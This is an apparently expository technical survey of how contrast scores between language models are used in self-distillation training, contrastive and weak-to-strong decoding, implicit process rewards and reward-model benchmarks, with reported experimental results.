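A worked solution can play the same part as a document. In on-policy self-distillation, a model first answers a question unaided. A copy of the model then scores that answer, token by token, with privileged context in its prompt. Here c is the privileged context and y<ₜ stands for the tokens before yₜ. The one-sided score compares the hinted model with the unaided one:

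dₜ = log p(yₜ | x, c, y<ₜ) − log p(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)

The two-sided score compares a helpful hint c₊ with a misleading hint c₋:

dₜ = log p(yₜ | x, c₊, y<ₜ) − log p(yₜ | x, c₋, y<ₜ)

Either score, added up over all tokens, is an ordinary contrast score for the whole answer.

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduced the method under the name OPSD. The hint is a reference solution followed by an instruction to solve the problem in one's own way. Training moves the probabilities of the model without the hint towards those of a copy that sees it. Zhao and colleagues found that the probabilities of a few stylistic tokens differed far more between the two contexts than those of mathematical tokens, so the stylistic tokens dominated the training signal. They capped how much any single vocabulary item could contribute.

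The usual alternative is GRPO (group relative policy optimization). It samples several answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, called its advantage, based on how the answer's reward compares with the group's average. If all the answers to a question succeed or all fail, that question provides no training signal. On Qwen3-1.7B, OPSD beat GRPO after the same number of training steps, although OPSD generated at most 1,024 tokens per answer during training and GRPO up to 16,000.

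*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) proposed SDPO, a related method that needs no reference solution. The hint is either feedback on the attempt, such as a runtime error, or a successful attempt by the same model. In the paper's example, Qwen3-8B writes a function that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." The one-sided score stays near zero for most of the code and turns negative around the mistake, although the feedback contains no corrected code.

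On competitive programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Across four sciences and a tool-use task, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. SDPO did not score higher on every task, however. After five hours of training on biology questions, Qwen3-8B reached 56.8% with SDPO and 59.9% with GRPO.

How much a hint shifts the probabilities depends heavily on what it contains. Li, Hong and Lan measured the average size of the one-sided score over 1,024 answers from Qwen3-8B on each of several mathematics benchmarks. It was 0.90 and 0.53 per token on two benchmarks where the hint was a full worked solution. When the hint was only the final answer, it was only 0.089 on one benchmark and 0.039 on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Most of that shift came near the end, where the solution states its result. With a successful attempt as the hint, AIME accuracy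 was more than five points higher than with GRPO.

### Whether the score tracks success

A hint score measures how a prediction changes when information is added to the context, whereas reinforcement learning depends on how the chance of success changes when the model picks a different token. Nguyen and colleagues proposed three questions to ask before using a hint score in place of that change in success: whether the score tracks success, whether the feedback came from the same answer that it helps to score, and what the training procedure does with the score.

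Nguyen and colleagues ran their main experiment on the 2025 AIME problems with gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. For each solution, a separate judge model received the problem, the reference solution and the full attempt, and wrote a helpful hint and a misleading one. The researchers then averaged the two-sided token scores over each solution. The AUC was 0.505 (95% interval 0.483 to 0.524), so a correct solution outscored an incorrect one only about half the time. Adjusting for length lowered the AUC to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing.

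The hints contained enough information for a judge model with the same inputs to pick the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases. A model's likelihoods and its explicit judgements can carry different information. The Mistral model's probabilities ranked answers better than its verdicts did, but in the AIME experiment the judgements were far better. The AIME judge was also a different model from the one that supplied the likelihoods.

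The same check gave a very different result for Qwen3-8B on biology questions. The hint was one sentence stating the correct answer, and the training method was SDPO with the one-sided score.

| Setting | AUC, all answers | AUC, answers to the same question | Held-out accuracy before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without written reasoning | 0.924 | 0.833 | 31.5% → 58.3% |
| With written reasoning | 0.813 | 0.709 | 26.3% → 54.3% |

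The AUCs may be high because the hint contains the answer. Stating the correct answer in the prompt raises the probability of responses that end with it and lowers the probability of those that end with a wrong answer. The score would then partly measure whether a response's final answer matches the hint. Li, Hong and Lan's finding that a bare answer mostly affects the final tokens supports this explanation, as does the lower AUC with written reasoning, where the final answer is a smaller share of the text. If this is right, a high AUC is only weak evidence that the score credits the right reasoning steps.

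Nguyen and colleagues conclude that checking whether a system separates correct from incorrect answers is a practical first screen. Their evidence is one system that failed the screen and trained badly and another that passed and trained well, but the two also differed in model, subject, hint and training method. The biology experiment also had no outcome-only run for comparison, and Hübotter and colleagues' results on the same subject suggest that such a run might have done at least as well.

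### Why a correct answer can score below zero

On AIME, the one-sided score averaged −0.033 per token for correct solutions and −0.050 for incorrect ones. In one set of solutions, more than 99% of the correct ones had a negative total, meaning that a hint pointing to the right answer made them less likely.

Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the reason with the equation 2z + 3 = 11. The hint says to subtract 3 and divide by 2, giving z = 4. The model's own solution is correct but opens with "Let's think step by step". Given the hint, the model would be more likely to start with the subtraction, so those opening words become less probable. This loss outweighs the gains on the steps that match the hint.

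For a fixed hint, an exact formula gives the average score of the model's correct answers:

average score = log (hinted chance of success / unaided chance of success) − KL

The KL term measures how differently the two contexts distribute probability among the correct answers. Suppose the hint raises the chance of success from 50% to 90%. For correct answers, the first term is then log(0.9/0.5), or +0.59. If the hint also shifts probability toward different wordings and methods, with a KL of 3, correct answers average −2.41. For incorrect answers, the first term is log(0.1/0.5), or −1.61, and with the same KL they average −4.61.

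A negative score is therefore not evidence against an answer, and zero is not a natural cutoff. In this example, correct answers still score 2.2 higher on average, so a ranking could work. But the effect of wording on the score varies from answer to answer, and if it varies by much more than 2.2, it will hide the difference between correct and incorrect answers. The two-sided score cancels the wording effects that both hints share, but not those that come from differences between the hints. In this experiment, the helpful hints included formatting advice more often than the misleading ones did.

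### Feedback from a different answer

When a judge writes feedback after reading a solution, the feedback describes that solution. For example, the note "do not divide by 4" mentions the step it criticizes. The solution can then gain or lose probability because it shares words with the feedback, regardless of the solution's quality. Nguyen and colleagues construct an extreme case in which each action determines its own feedback and earns a point for matching it, so every action gets the maximum score.

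They tested for this by scoring each solution with feedback written for another solution to the same problem. They randomly assigned solutions to two groups to decide which ones supplied feedback for which. One version of the feedback hid certain values, as in the main experiment. Another contrasted correct facts from partway through a solution with incorrect ones.

| Source of the feedback | AUC | AUC adjusted for length |
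|---|---|---|
| Same solution | 0.588 | 0.551 |
| Another solution, values hidden | 0.512 | 0.485 |
| Another solution, correct against incorrect facts | 0.416 | 0.446 |

The 0.588 for a solution's own feedback was barely distinguishable from chance, with an interval of 0.500 to 0.673. Feedback from other solutions did no better. The 0.416 in the last row rose to 0.587 when the comparison covered only solutions to the same problem, so the direction of the score was unstable. Removing the circularity was sound in principle, but the scores showed no reliable signal.

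Other results cast doubt on how much the content of a hint matters. In experiments by Ichihara and colleagues (2026), cited by Nguyen and colleagues, OPSD kept much of its benefit when the hint was a worked solution to a different problem, even when that solution was corrupted. Self-distillation may partly teach a model to write the way it does when it is shown an example.

### What training did with the scores

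Nguyen and colleagues then trained gpt-oss-20b in six ways, from the same starting point and on the same data. One run used only the outcome, giving each solution an advantage equal to its result minus the average result of the other attempts at that problem. The other five added token scores to this advantage in different ways. The table gives the average accuracy over four attempts at each AIME problem.

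| Training signal | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 64.2% |
| Outcome and scores, weakened where the model was confident | 33.9% |
| Outcome and scores, with extreme values clipped | 27.5% |
| Outcome and scores, both weakened and clipped | 30.0% |
| Outcome and scores, with a full penalty for drifting from a reference model | 24.2% |
| Outcome and scores, with a partial penalty | 25.0% |

Every run with token scores finished at least 30 points below the outcome-only run. Nguyen and colleagues trained only one model per method, but the gaps are too large to come from sampling error over problems. Unfinished answers do not explain them either, since at least 94% of the answers from the token-score runs included a final result in the required format. The outcome-only model ran out of space on 23% of its answers and still scored about twice as high.

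A separate analysis suggests that the harm came from the tokens where the model was most uncertain. The most uncertain tenth of tokens carried between 57% and 71% of the total weight of the token scores. Several continuations are plausible at these tokens, so a hint can easily change the probabilities without making success any more likely. If the score is no better than chance, it adds its largest errors at these tokens.

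The training procedure can also change the sign of a token's score. Before using the scores, Nguyen and colleagues subtracted the average score over all the tokens the model could have chosen at that point. For a one-sided score, this average is never positive, so subtracting it raises every token's score, and some negative scores become positive. In the equation example, the total rises from −2.6 to −0.6. Checking the raw score is not enough, because training uses the adjusted one.

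### Letting the outcome set the direction

One reply to these failures is to let a verified outcome decide whether to reinforce an answer, and to use the contrast only to decide how strongly to adjust each token. Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EviSD*, did this for models that answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. When the model writes a search query, the hint contains the passages that a good search should find. When it writes a final answer, the hint contains the correct answer. With A as the advantage from the outcome and d as the one-sided score, each token's new advantage is

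A + λ · |A| · tanh(τ · d)

The tanh function keeps the last factor between −1 and 1. With λ = 0.2 and τ = 5, the score can change a token's credit by at most 20%, so it can never reverse the credit's sign. The score adds no signal when the outcome provides none. The adjustment applies only to the words of search queries and final answers, which made up 7% to 15% of the text.

In one failed attempt, the model searched for a character named Reg Cattermole in the wrong film, "Rock and Chips". Every token started with an advantage of −0.372. The hint made "Reg" slightly more likely, with a score of +0.116, which raised its advantage to −0.333. It made "Rock" much less likely, with a score of −11.628, but the cap meant that its advantage fell only to −0.446. Without a cap, this one token could have dominated the update.

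With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, EviSD averaged 50.8% exact matches over seven benchmarks. The best competing methods averaged 49.0%, and Search-R1, which learns from the outcome, averaged 39.6%. Plain OPSD with the correct answer as the hint collapsed to 8.4%. Applying EviSD's adjustment to the whole response, including the reasoning, lowered its average to 43.7%, so restricting which parts of the response the score affects mattered as well as limiting the score's size. The exact hint mattered less, since replacing all the supporting passages with merely related ones on a smaller model reduced the average only from 44.2% to 43.6%.

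Anchoring the token score to the outcome is not enough. Three of the five failed runs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiment prevented the score from reversing the outcome's sign, and all five turned the score off when the outcome gave no signal. One likely difference from EviSD is the size of the adjustment. If four of eight attempts succeed, a correct one has an advantage of 0.57. In those three runs, the score could add or subtract up to 0.5 before any final clipping, which could remove almost all of a token's credit. EviSD's limit for the same advantage would be 0.11. EviSD also did not adjust credit for the reasoning, and its hints came from annotated evidence, not from a judge's description of the attempt.

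Keeping the sign of each token's credit also does not preserve the direction of the overall update. In a two-token example from Nguyen and colleagues, giving the tokens equal credit moves two parameters by 1/8 each. Shifting almost all the credit to the first token moves the first parameter by nearly 1/4 and the second hardly at all, even though every sign and the total credit stay the same.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hint-Informed Self-Distillation for Reasoning Segmentation*, limited the score further by using it only on successful answers. Their model finds the object in an image that a question refers to, and the hint describes the object and how to tell it from similar ones. The hint doesn't explain why a particular answer failed, so using it to penalize some tokens in a failed answer more heavily could punish harmless ones. The score changed a token's credit by at most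 5%, and its influence fell to zero over the first quarter of training. On the main benchmark, the average overlap between the predicted and true regions was 60.5%, compared with 57.5% for the strongest earlier method that they retrained, and the written reasoning shrank from about 79 tokens to 14.

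## Scoring tokens and chunks while the answer is being written

Training with hints gives every token its own score, but only after the model has finished its answer. A system can also compute a contrast score partway through an answer and use it to choose the next token or to keep the best of several candidate continuations. This is useful only if the score of a partial answer helps predict how good the finished answer will be.

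### What a partial score predicts

An answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so the contrast score is too:

S(x, y) = Σ [log p₁(yₜ | x, y<ₜ) − log p₂(yₜ | x, y<ₜ)]

Stopping the sum after t tokens gives a partial score, Sₜ. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, proved that it has an exact relation to the final score:

exp(Sₜ) = average of exp(S) over all the ways the denominator model could finish the answer

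The earlier example had three answers, A, B and C, with rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose B and C both begin with "Yes" and A begins with "No". The tuned model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.821 and the reference model gives it 0.5, so the partial score after "Yes" is log(0.821/0.5), or +0.50. From there, the reference model would finish with B 60% of the time and C 40% of the time. Their final scores are −0.03 and +0.97, which average +0.37 when weighted by those probabilities. The partial score is higher because averaging the exponentials gives high scores more weight. A partial score always lies between the plain average and the best final score still possible.

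For an ideally tuned pair, the partial score is also a forecast of reward. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Search*, give the relation

β · Sₜ = V(text so far) − V(prompt)

where V is the reward that the tuned model can expect from that point on, minus the penalty for drifting from the reference model along the way. In the example, V rises from 1.03 to 1.52 when the answer begins with "Yes". A search can therefore drop partial answers with low scores, because their prospects really are worse.

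Yuan and colleagues' identity holds for any two models, but for most pairs the partial score predicts only the final contrast score. If answers with bullet points get higher final scores, the partial score predicts bullet points. Like the score of a finished answer, it also indicates which model the text probably came from, which is different from whether the text will lead to a right answer. With a large and a small model, the partial score can predict success only if the large model succeeds more often, so that text typical of it is more likely to lead to a right answer. This is plausible for mathematics problems, but no derivation guarantees it.

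The identity also assumes that the denominator model writes the rest of the answer. If another model continues the text, the average final score can be quite different.

### Choosing one token at a time

Xiang Lisa Li and colleagues introduced contrastive decoding in 2022 to make open-ended text more fluent and coherent, and O'Brien and Lewis applied it to reasoning in 2023. At each step, the method favours the tokens whose log-probability under a large model most exceeds their log-probability under a small one.

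On its own, this rule would often pick nonsense. Suppose the next word in an answer about bread has a 0.6 probability of being "yeast" under the large model and 0.3 under the small one, a contrast of +0.69. If "Tuesday" has a probability of one in 100,000 under the large model and one in 100 million under the small one, its contrast is +6.9, so the rule would choose it over "yeast". Contrastive decoding therefore applies a plausibility cutoff that excludes every token whose probability under the large model is below some fraction λ of the most probable token's. With λ = 0.1, the cutoff in this example is 0.06, which excludes "Tuesday". Where the large model gives one token a probability of 0.98, no other token can pass the cutoff, so the contrast affects the choice only where several continuations are plausible.

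*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) connects this method to the implicit reward. If the two models are a preference-tuned model and its reference, each token's contrast is its share of the implicit reward, so favouring high-contrast tokens should produce answers with a high total. The match is only approximate, because the best token at one step can lead to worse options later. The paper's version of the token score is

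(1 − α) · (log p₁ − log p₂) + α · log p₁

Setting α to 1 gives ordinary decoding from the tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the contrast alone. In tests with two 3-billion-parameter models, the implicit reward fell steadily as α rose, while answer length hardly changed. A separate measure of reward stayed fairly high up to α = 0.5 and then dropped sharply.

The experimenters then used the decoded answers to train larger models. They tuned each 3B model with DPO and generated answers by contrasting it with its untuned version. They fine-tuned a larger model on these answers, then ran DPO on it with the decoded answer as preferred and the larger model's own ordinary answer as dispreferred. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

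| Training of the larger model | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the tuned 3B model's ordinary answers | 33.0 | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning on contrastively decoded answers | 38.7 | 33.7 |
| The same, followed by DPO | 43.0 | 38.3 |

The second and third rows differ in how the small models generated their answers, and contrastive decoding added 5 to 6 points. The DPO stage is harder to interpret, because nobody checked that the decoded answer in each pair was the better one. For the Qwen model, this stage raised the raw win rate by 8.8 points but the length-controlled rate by only 4.3, which suggests that the answers also became longer.

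### Weak-to-strong search

Contrastive decoding needs two models with the same vocabulary because it compares their probabilities for each possible next token. Zhou and colleagues avoided this restriction by letting a large model write chunks of text and using a small tuned pair only to score them. The search keeps W partial answers at a time. The large model extends each one with K different chunks of L tokens, the small pair scores each of the W × K extended answers from its first token, and the search keeps the best W. When all W are complete, it returns the highest-scoring one. If the large model has a different vocabulary, the system converts its tokens to text and retokenizes it for the small models. The method never needs the large model's probabilities, so it also works with models available only through a text interface.

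The search has no plausibility cutoff, but sampling has a similar effect because a chunk can be selected only if the large model generated it, which rules out nearly all nonsense. With W = 1 and chunks long enough to hold a whole answer, the method becomes best-of-N.

Zhou and colleagues first tuned GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on two tasks with a known reward, writing positive film reviews and summarizing Reddit posts. They then used the tuned and untuned versions to guide models with up to 8 billion parameters. In summarization, the search beat the other methods that left the large model unchanged, and it nearly matched direct tuning of the large model. In the review task, it came second to emulated fine-tuning, which adds the small pair's contrast to the large model's log-probabilities at every token. Zhou and colleagues suggest that token-level changes are enough for this task because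 sentiment depends on small word choices. Shorter chunks also worked best for reviews, while chunks of intermediate length worked best for summaries.

The experiments on general instructions used two public 7B pairs, each a DPO model and the SFT model it came from. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Best-of-N applied the same contrast score to whole answers, with the same number of samples in parallel.

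| Model that wrote the answers | Unguided | Zephyr pair, best-of-N | Zephyr pair, search | Tulu pair, best-of-N | Tulu pair, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 10.1 | 13.1 | 13.7 | 11.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama-2-70b-chat | 16.2 | 17.6 | 19.1 | 16.7 | 19.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 22.9 | 25.4 | 27.2 | 22.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 34.4 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 36.0 | 39.1 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | 16.0 | 19.6 | 20.1 | 18.6 | 19.8 |

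Search beat best-of-N in all ten comparisons, by an average of 1.7 points, though several of the gaps are small for a test with 805 prompts, and the comparisons share those prompts. The tuned Tulu model scored only 9.5%, against 9.0% for its untuned version, yet the contrast between them improved a model that started at 34.4%. As with Zhu and colleagues' small Qwen models, a pair of models can provide useful information about preferences even if neither writes good answers.

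The contrast seems to have been necessary. Zhou and colleagues also tried ordinary beam search, which looks for answers with a high likelihood under the large model, without using the small pair. With this method, Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 22.9% to 21.9% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct rose from 34.4% to 34.9%.

### Chunk-level guided generation

Chegini and Feizi (2026), in *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, reversed the roles. In their method, the small model writes, and the large one only scores. Neither has to be a tuned version of the other. The procedure repeats four steps until the chosen chunk ends the answer:

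1. The small model samples k continuations of the text so far, each L tokens long.
2. The large model computes the average log-probability per token of each chunk.
3. The system subtracts the small model's average for the same chunk.
4. It adds the chunk with the highest difference to the text and discards the others.

The score covers only the new chunk, whereas Zhou and colleagues score the whole text. With a single partial answer, both scores give the same ranking because all the candidates share the same beginning. The small model writes the text and its likelihood is also the denominator in the score, which is close to what Yuan and colleagues' identity assumes. A chunk's score therefore roughly predicts what the final contrast would be if the small model continued unguided.

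Chegini and Feizi used Qwen2.5-32B to score chunks written by Qwen2.5-1.5B, and Llama-3.1-70B to score chunks written by Llama-3.2-1B. They compared the method with majority voting, which takes the most common final answer among k complete solutions. They also compared it with a search guided by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a trained process reward model, which scores the steps of a solution rather than the finished answer. The table gives accuracies on three mathematics benchmarks at k = 32 and L = 20.

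| Method | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH | Qwen, Minerva | Llama, GSM8K | Llama, MATH | Llama, Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 79.7 | 63.0 | 26.1 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 7.4 |
| Best-of-32, large model's likelihood | 80.7 | 52.6 | 21.3 | 60.2 | 32.2 | 11.4 |
| Chunks, large model's likelihood | 90.4 | 67.4 | 36.0 | 81.2 | 44.2 | 15.4 |
| Chunks, contrast | 92.5 | 68.8 | 39.0 | 83.9 | 46.4 | 21.7 |
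| Search with the 72B process reward model | 92.3 | 69.8 | 32.4 | 77.3 | 46.8 | 12.5 |
| Large model answering alone | 94.8 | 78.0 | 50.0 | 95.1 | 68.0 | 46.0 |

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama pair scored 83.9% with the contrast, compared with 56.0% with majority voting. On Minerva Math, the Qwen pair scored 39.0% with the contrast, compared with 32.4% for the search with the process reward model. The process reward model had a small advantage only on MATH.

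Most of the improvement over best-of-32 came from scoring chunks instead of whole answers. Averaged over these benchmarks and two smaller ones, AMC23 and AIME24, this change added about 13 points for the Qwen pair and 12 for the Llama pair at k = 32. Subtracting the small model's likelihood then added 3.5 points for Qwen and 2.6 for Llama.

The comparison with the process reward model also depends on how often each method chooses. Chegini and Feizi ran a matched version, using the chunk length that brought the number of choices closest to the number of reasoning steps. For GSM8K and Minerva Math this was 20 tokens, so their results in the table don't change. For AMC23 it was 50, and the contrast's lead with the Qwen pair shrank from 7.5 points to 3.4. On AIME24, a lead of 2.2 points disappeared. These two benchmarks have only 40 and 30 questions, so even averages over three runs are imprecise.

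The large model was more accurate in every column of the table when it answered the questions itself. At k = 8, it had to score roughly 1,450 candidate tokens over about nine rounds for an average GSM8K solution, while its own solutions averaged 164 tokens. Scoring many tokens in parallel is faster than writing them one after another, and any saving depends on how much faster.

With a stronger writer, Qwen2.5-7B guided by Qwen2.5-72B at k = 16, the contrast averaged 63.7% over the five benchmarks. This was 3.6 points above majority voting but 1.5 points below the search with the process reward model. On GSM8K it did not improve on majority voting, scoring 91.7% against 91.9%. Chegini and Feizi point out that these two models were closer in ability than the earlier pair. The 72B model's average accuracy was 11 points above the 7B model's, while the 32B model's was 27 points above the 1.5B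 model's. A smaller gap may make the contrast less informative, but one extra pair is not enough to establish this.

Longer reasoning does not explain the gains. At k = 8, guided solutions to GSM8K problems averaged 173 tokens, compared with 311 for the search with the process reward model. All these tests used mathematics problems and pairs from a single model family, so they don't show whether the method works for code or for unrelated models.

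### Why the chunks have equal length

Process reward models usually score natural reasoning steps, which vary in length. Chegini and Feizi tested whether a likelihood could score these steps too. They split the small Qwen model's solutions into steps and plotted the 32B model's average log-probability per token for the first two steps against step length. Longer steps scored higher, even though the average already divides by the number of tokens.

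They do not explain the pattern, but a likely reason is that a step's first tokens are the hardest to predict, because they determine what the step will do and the rest often follows from them. Suppose the first five tokens average −1.5 each and all later ones −0.2. A 10-token step then averages −0.85 and a 40-token step −0.36, even if their reasoning is equally good. Length normalization corrects for the number of tokens, but not for the share of them that are hard to predict.

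Comparing candidate chunks that start at the same point and have the same number of tokens avoids this problem. A chunk can still be shorter than the others if the answer ends partway through it.

This test used the large model's likelihood, not the contrast. The later tokens of a step are probably easier for the small model to predict too, so the subtraction would probably remove some of the bias. Chegini and Feizi did not measure how much would remain. The plot also combines many problems, so some of the slope could come from problems whose solutions have long and predictable steps.

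Accuracy was stable for chunks of 10 and 20 tokens. At 50 tokens, it began to fall on GSM8K and Minerva Math, but the Qwen pair did best at that length on MATH.

### Why choosing among finished answers did worse

Chegini and Feizi attribute the poor best-of-N results to scoring only finished solutions. A small model may make an early mistake in every solution, and no scorer can correct it by choosing among them at the end. Choosing between chunks during generation can keep the mistake from affecting later steps. In three of their settings, guided generation solved more problems than a perfect selector could have solved by choosing among k unguided solutions.

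But timing cannot be the whole explanation. On MATH, at least one of the Qwen model's 32 solutions was correct for 83.8% of problems, yet the solution with the highest average likelihood was correct for only 52.6%. The small model got 52.8% with a single attempt, so selecting by likelihood added nothing. Increasing k from 8 to 32 made more correct solutions available but lowered the accuracy of the selected ones from 55.8% to 52.6%.

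A score that fails on whole solutions can still work on chunks because chunks are much easier to compare. Two 20-token continuations of the same text differ in a few choices, while two complete solutions may differ in method, layout and length. Each of these differences changes the likelihood, whether or not it affects correctness.

The best-of-N row in the table uses the large model's likelihood alone, so it does not show how well the contrast ranks finished solutions. Chegini and Feizi tested this only in their experiment on chunk length, where the longest setting, 2,048 tokens, covers a complete solution. Their plot, which gives no exact numbers, shows accuracy dropping sharply at that setting on all three benchmarks, so the subtraction did not fix the ranking of whole solutions. In Zhou and colleagues' chat experiments, waiting until the answer was finished lowered performance by less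 than 2 points on average. They scored answers with a preference-tuned pair, and a chat answer can recover from a weak sentence more easily than a proof can from a wrong equation.

### Training the contrast to score steps

Yuan and colleagues used the same sum over tokens but trained the numerator model for the purpose. Labelling individual steps is expensive. One common method, Math-Shepherd, estimates the quality of a step by sampling several continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. With ten steps and eight continuations each, a single solution requires 80 more. Yuan and colleagues needed only a label for the finished solution, l, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. One version of their method minimizes

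−[l · log σ(β · S) + (1 − l) · log(1 − σ(β · S))]

where S is the contrast between the model in training and its starting point. Another version applies DPO to pairs of correct and incorrect solutions. After training, the sum over one step's tokens serves as that step's reward, which they call an implicit process reward. The result is a trained reward model in the form of a contrast, so unlike Chegini and Feizi's method it requires both labels and training.

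They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each, then used it to choose the best of N solutions to MATH problems, scoring each solution by its lowest step reward. Averaged over three solution-writing models and three values of N, accuracy was 50.4% for the DPO version and 48.4% for the version trained with the loss above. Their own implementation of Math-Shepherd reached 47.8% and took about 39 times as much computation as the version with that loss. Scoring by the likelihood of the Llama model without this training gave 45.8%.

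After training, the denominator made little difference. When Yuan and colleagues left it out of the DPO version's scores, accuracy at N = 64 fell from 28.8% to 27.8% for solutions by a Mistral model and rose from 72.2% to 73.2% for solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The DPO version is another model that ranks answers better than it writes them. Its own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2% to 25.8% after training.

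### The mismatch between training and use

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that this training constrains only the total reward, not how it is divided among the steps. Suppose a correct solution should score +3. A model can satisfy the loss by giving +3 to the decisive step, by spreading it over every token, or by giving it all to a formatting habit that correct solutions share.

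This is consistent with the identity, under which the final scores determine every partial score. The identity averages over all possible continuations, but only a few of them are labelled in training. If the final scores are wrong for the unlabelled continuations, the partial scores will be wrong too.

The identity also limits how large the total score S can be. The partial score is zero before the first token, so exp(S) must average 1 over the reference model's answers. If half of those answers are correct and all the correct ones score the same, S cannot exceed log 2 for them. With Yuan and colleagues' β of 0.05, σ(β · S) is then at most 0.51. The loss treats this number as the probability that a solution is correct, but it can approach 1 only for a small share of correct solutions, such as the ones in the training data.

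Best-of-N tests may not reveal bad step rewards. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) compared process reward models by having each choose among eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Two implicit models averaged 60.0% and 60.1% accuracy over three benchmarks, and seven other models trained with labels averaged between 60.0% and 60.8%. Always picking a correct solution when there was one would have given 69.1%. Their own model learned without labels, from a language model's probabilities for "correct" and "incorrect" marks after each step, and reached 60.1%.

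Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether the rewards could locate mistakes. Their alternative trains on every prefix of a solution, meaning the text up to each successive token. Training raises the prefix's average contrast per token if the full solution succeeded and lowers it if the solution failed. A prefix from a failed solution may contain no mistake yet, but over many solutions the labels average out to how often similar prefixes lead to success.

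The table compares methods on two Qwen3 models. Best-of-N scores are averages over two benchmarks and three values of N. On ProcessBench, a method must find the first wrong step in a solution, and the F1 score combines accuracy on faulty solutions with accuracy on correct ones. Li and colleagues derived the endogenous reward from a single model's logits.

| Score | 0.6B, best-of-N | 0.6B, ProcessBench | 8B, best-of-N | 8B, ProcessBench |
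|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endogenous reward | 21.2 | 30.6 | 40.5 | 30.8 |
| Contrast trained with DPO | 26.3 | 27.8 | 46.7 | 42.4 |
| Contrast trained on whole solutions | 25.1 | 25.4 | 46.7 | 42.2 |
| Contrast trained on every prefix | 28.1 | 39.1 | 46.8 | 45.6 |

With the 8B model, the three trained contrasts were almost equal at choosing finished solutions, but training on prefixes improved the detection of mistakes by more than 3 points. With the 0.6B model, the improvement was at least 11 points, and the other two contrasts were worse at detecting mistakes than the endogenous reward. The low scores are partly due to ProcessBench solutions having a different format from the training solutions. That difference applied to all three contrasts, however, and the one trained on prefixes still scored highest.

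Which prefixes to weight most heavily in training depends on how a developer will use the score. On the 0.6B model, giving more weight to late prefixes raised best-of-N accuracy on MATH-500 from 45.2% to 46.5%, while giving more weight to early ones raised the ProcessBench score from 39.1 to 40.1.

Even the score trained on prefixes barely predicted the effect of single tokens. Gao and colleagues cut solutions at random points, tried each of the five most probable next tokens, and let the model finish. Across 2,500 such branches, the prefix's accumulated score predicted success with an AUC of 0.64, but the change in score from the one new token had a correlation of only 0.02 with the outcome. A low correlation was to be expected, because one token rarely decides a long solution and a single completion is a noisy measure of its effect.

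The scores still helped in reinforcement learning when Gao and colleagues added them to a reward for correct final answers. With only the reward for correct answers, the 0.6B and 8B models averaged 14.5% and 33.5% accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. Adding token scores from the DPO contrast changed these averages to 14.0% and 34.3%, while adding scores from the contrast trained on prefixes raised them to 16.3% and 36.3%.

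## How contrast scores compare with trained reward models

There are two ways to compare a contrast score with a trained reward model. An experimenter can train both on the same labelled comparisons and see which ranks new answers better. Or a user can compute the contrast from existing models, with no labels for the task, and compare it with available reward models. The first method isolates the effect of scoring by likelihood, and most of the careful evidence comes from it. The second is closer to what users do, but the models also differ in training data, size and age.

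### Existing models on RewardBench

In *RewardBench*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of the second kind, scoring more than 80 models, including many chat models tuned with DPO. They scored the DPO models by implicit reward, and only where the reference model was available. The table gives accuracies for five of the models. The last column covers older collections of human preferences, such as Anthropic's helpfulness data and OpenAI's summaries.

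| Model | Type of score | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B | Trained reward model | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Trained reward model | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit reward | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | Implicit reward | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 |
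| Qwen1.5-14B-Chat | Implicit reward | 57.3 | 70.2 | 76.3 | 89.6 | 41.2 |

The best implicit reward scored 77.4% overall, and the best trained reward model scored 89.0%. On ordinary chat, several implicit rewards did as well as the leading trained models. On the older test sets, the implicit rewards scored close to chance, while the leading trained models scored between 71% and 75%. Some trained models had an advantage there because they were trained on the training portions of the same datasets, but Starling-RM-34B was not and still scored 71.4%.

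The implicit rewards were also uneven across categories. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat did better on hard chat than every trained reward model in the top 20 except ArmoRM, but it ranked only 57.3% of ordinary chat pairs correctly. Larger models were not reliably better. The Tulu 2 models' overall score rose from 71.7% at 7 billion parameters to 76.1% at 70 billion, but Qwen1.5-72B-Chat scored slightly lower than the 7B version.

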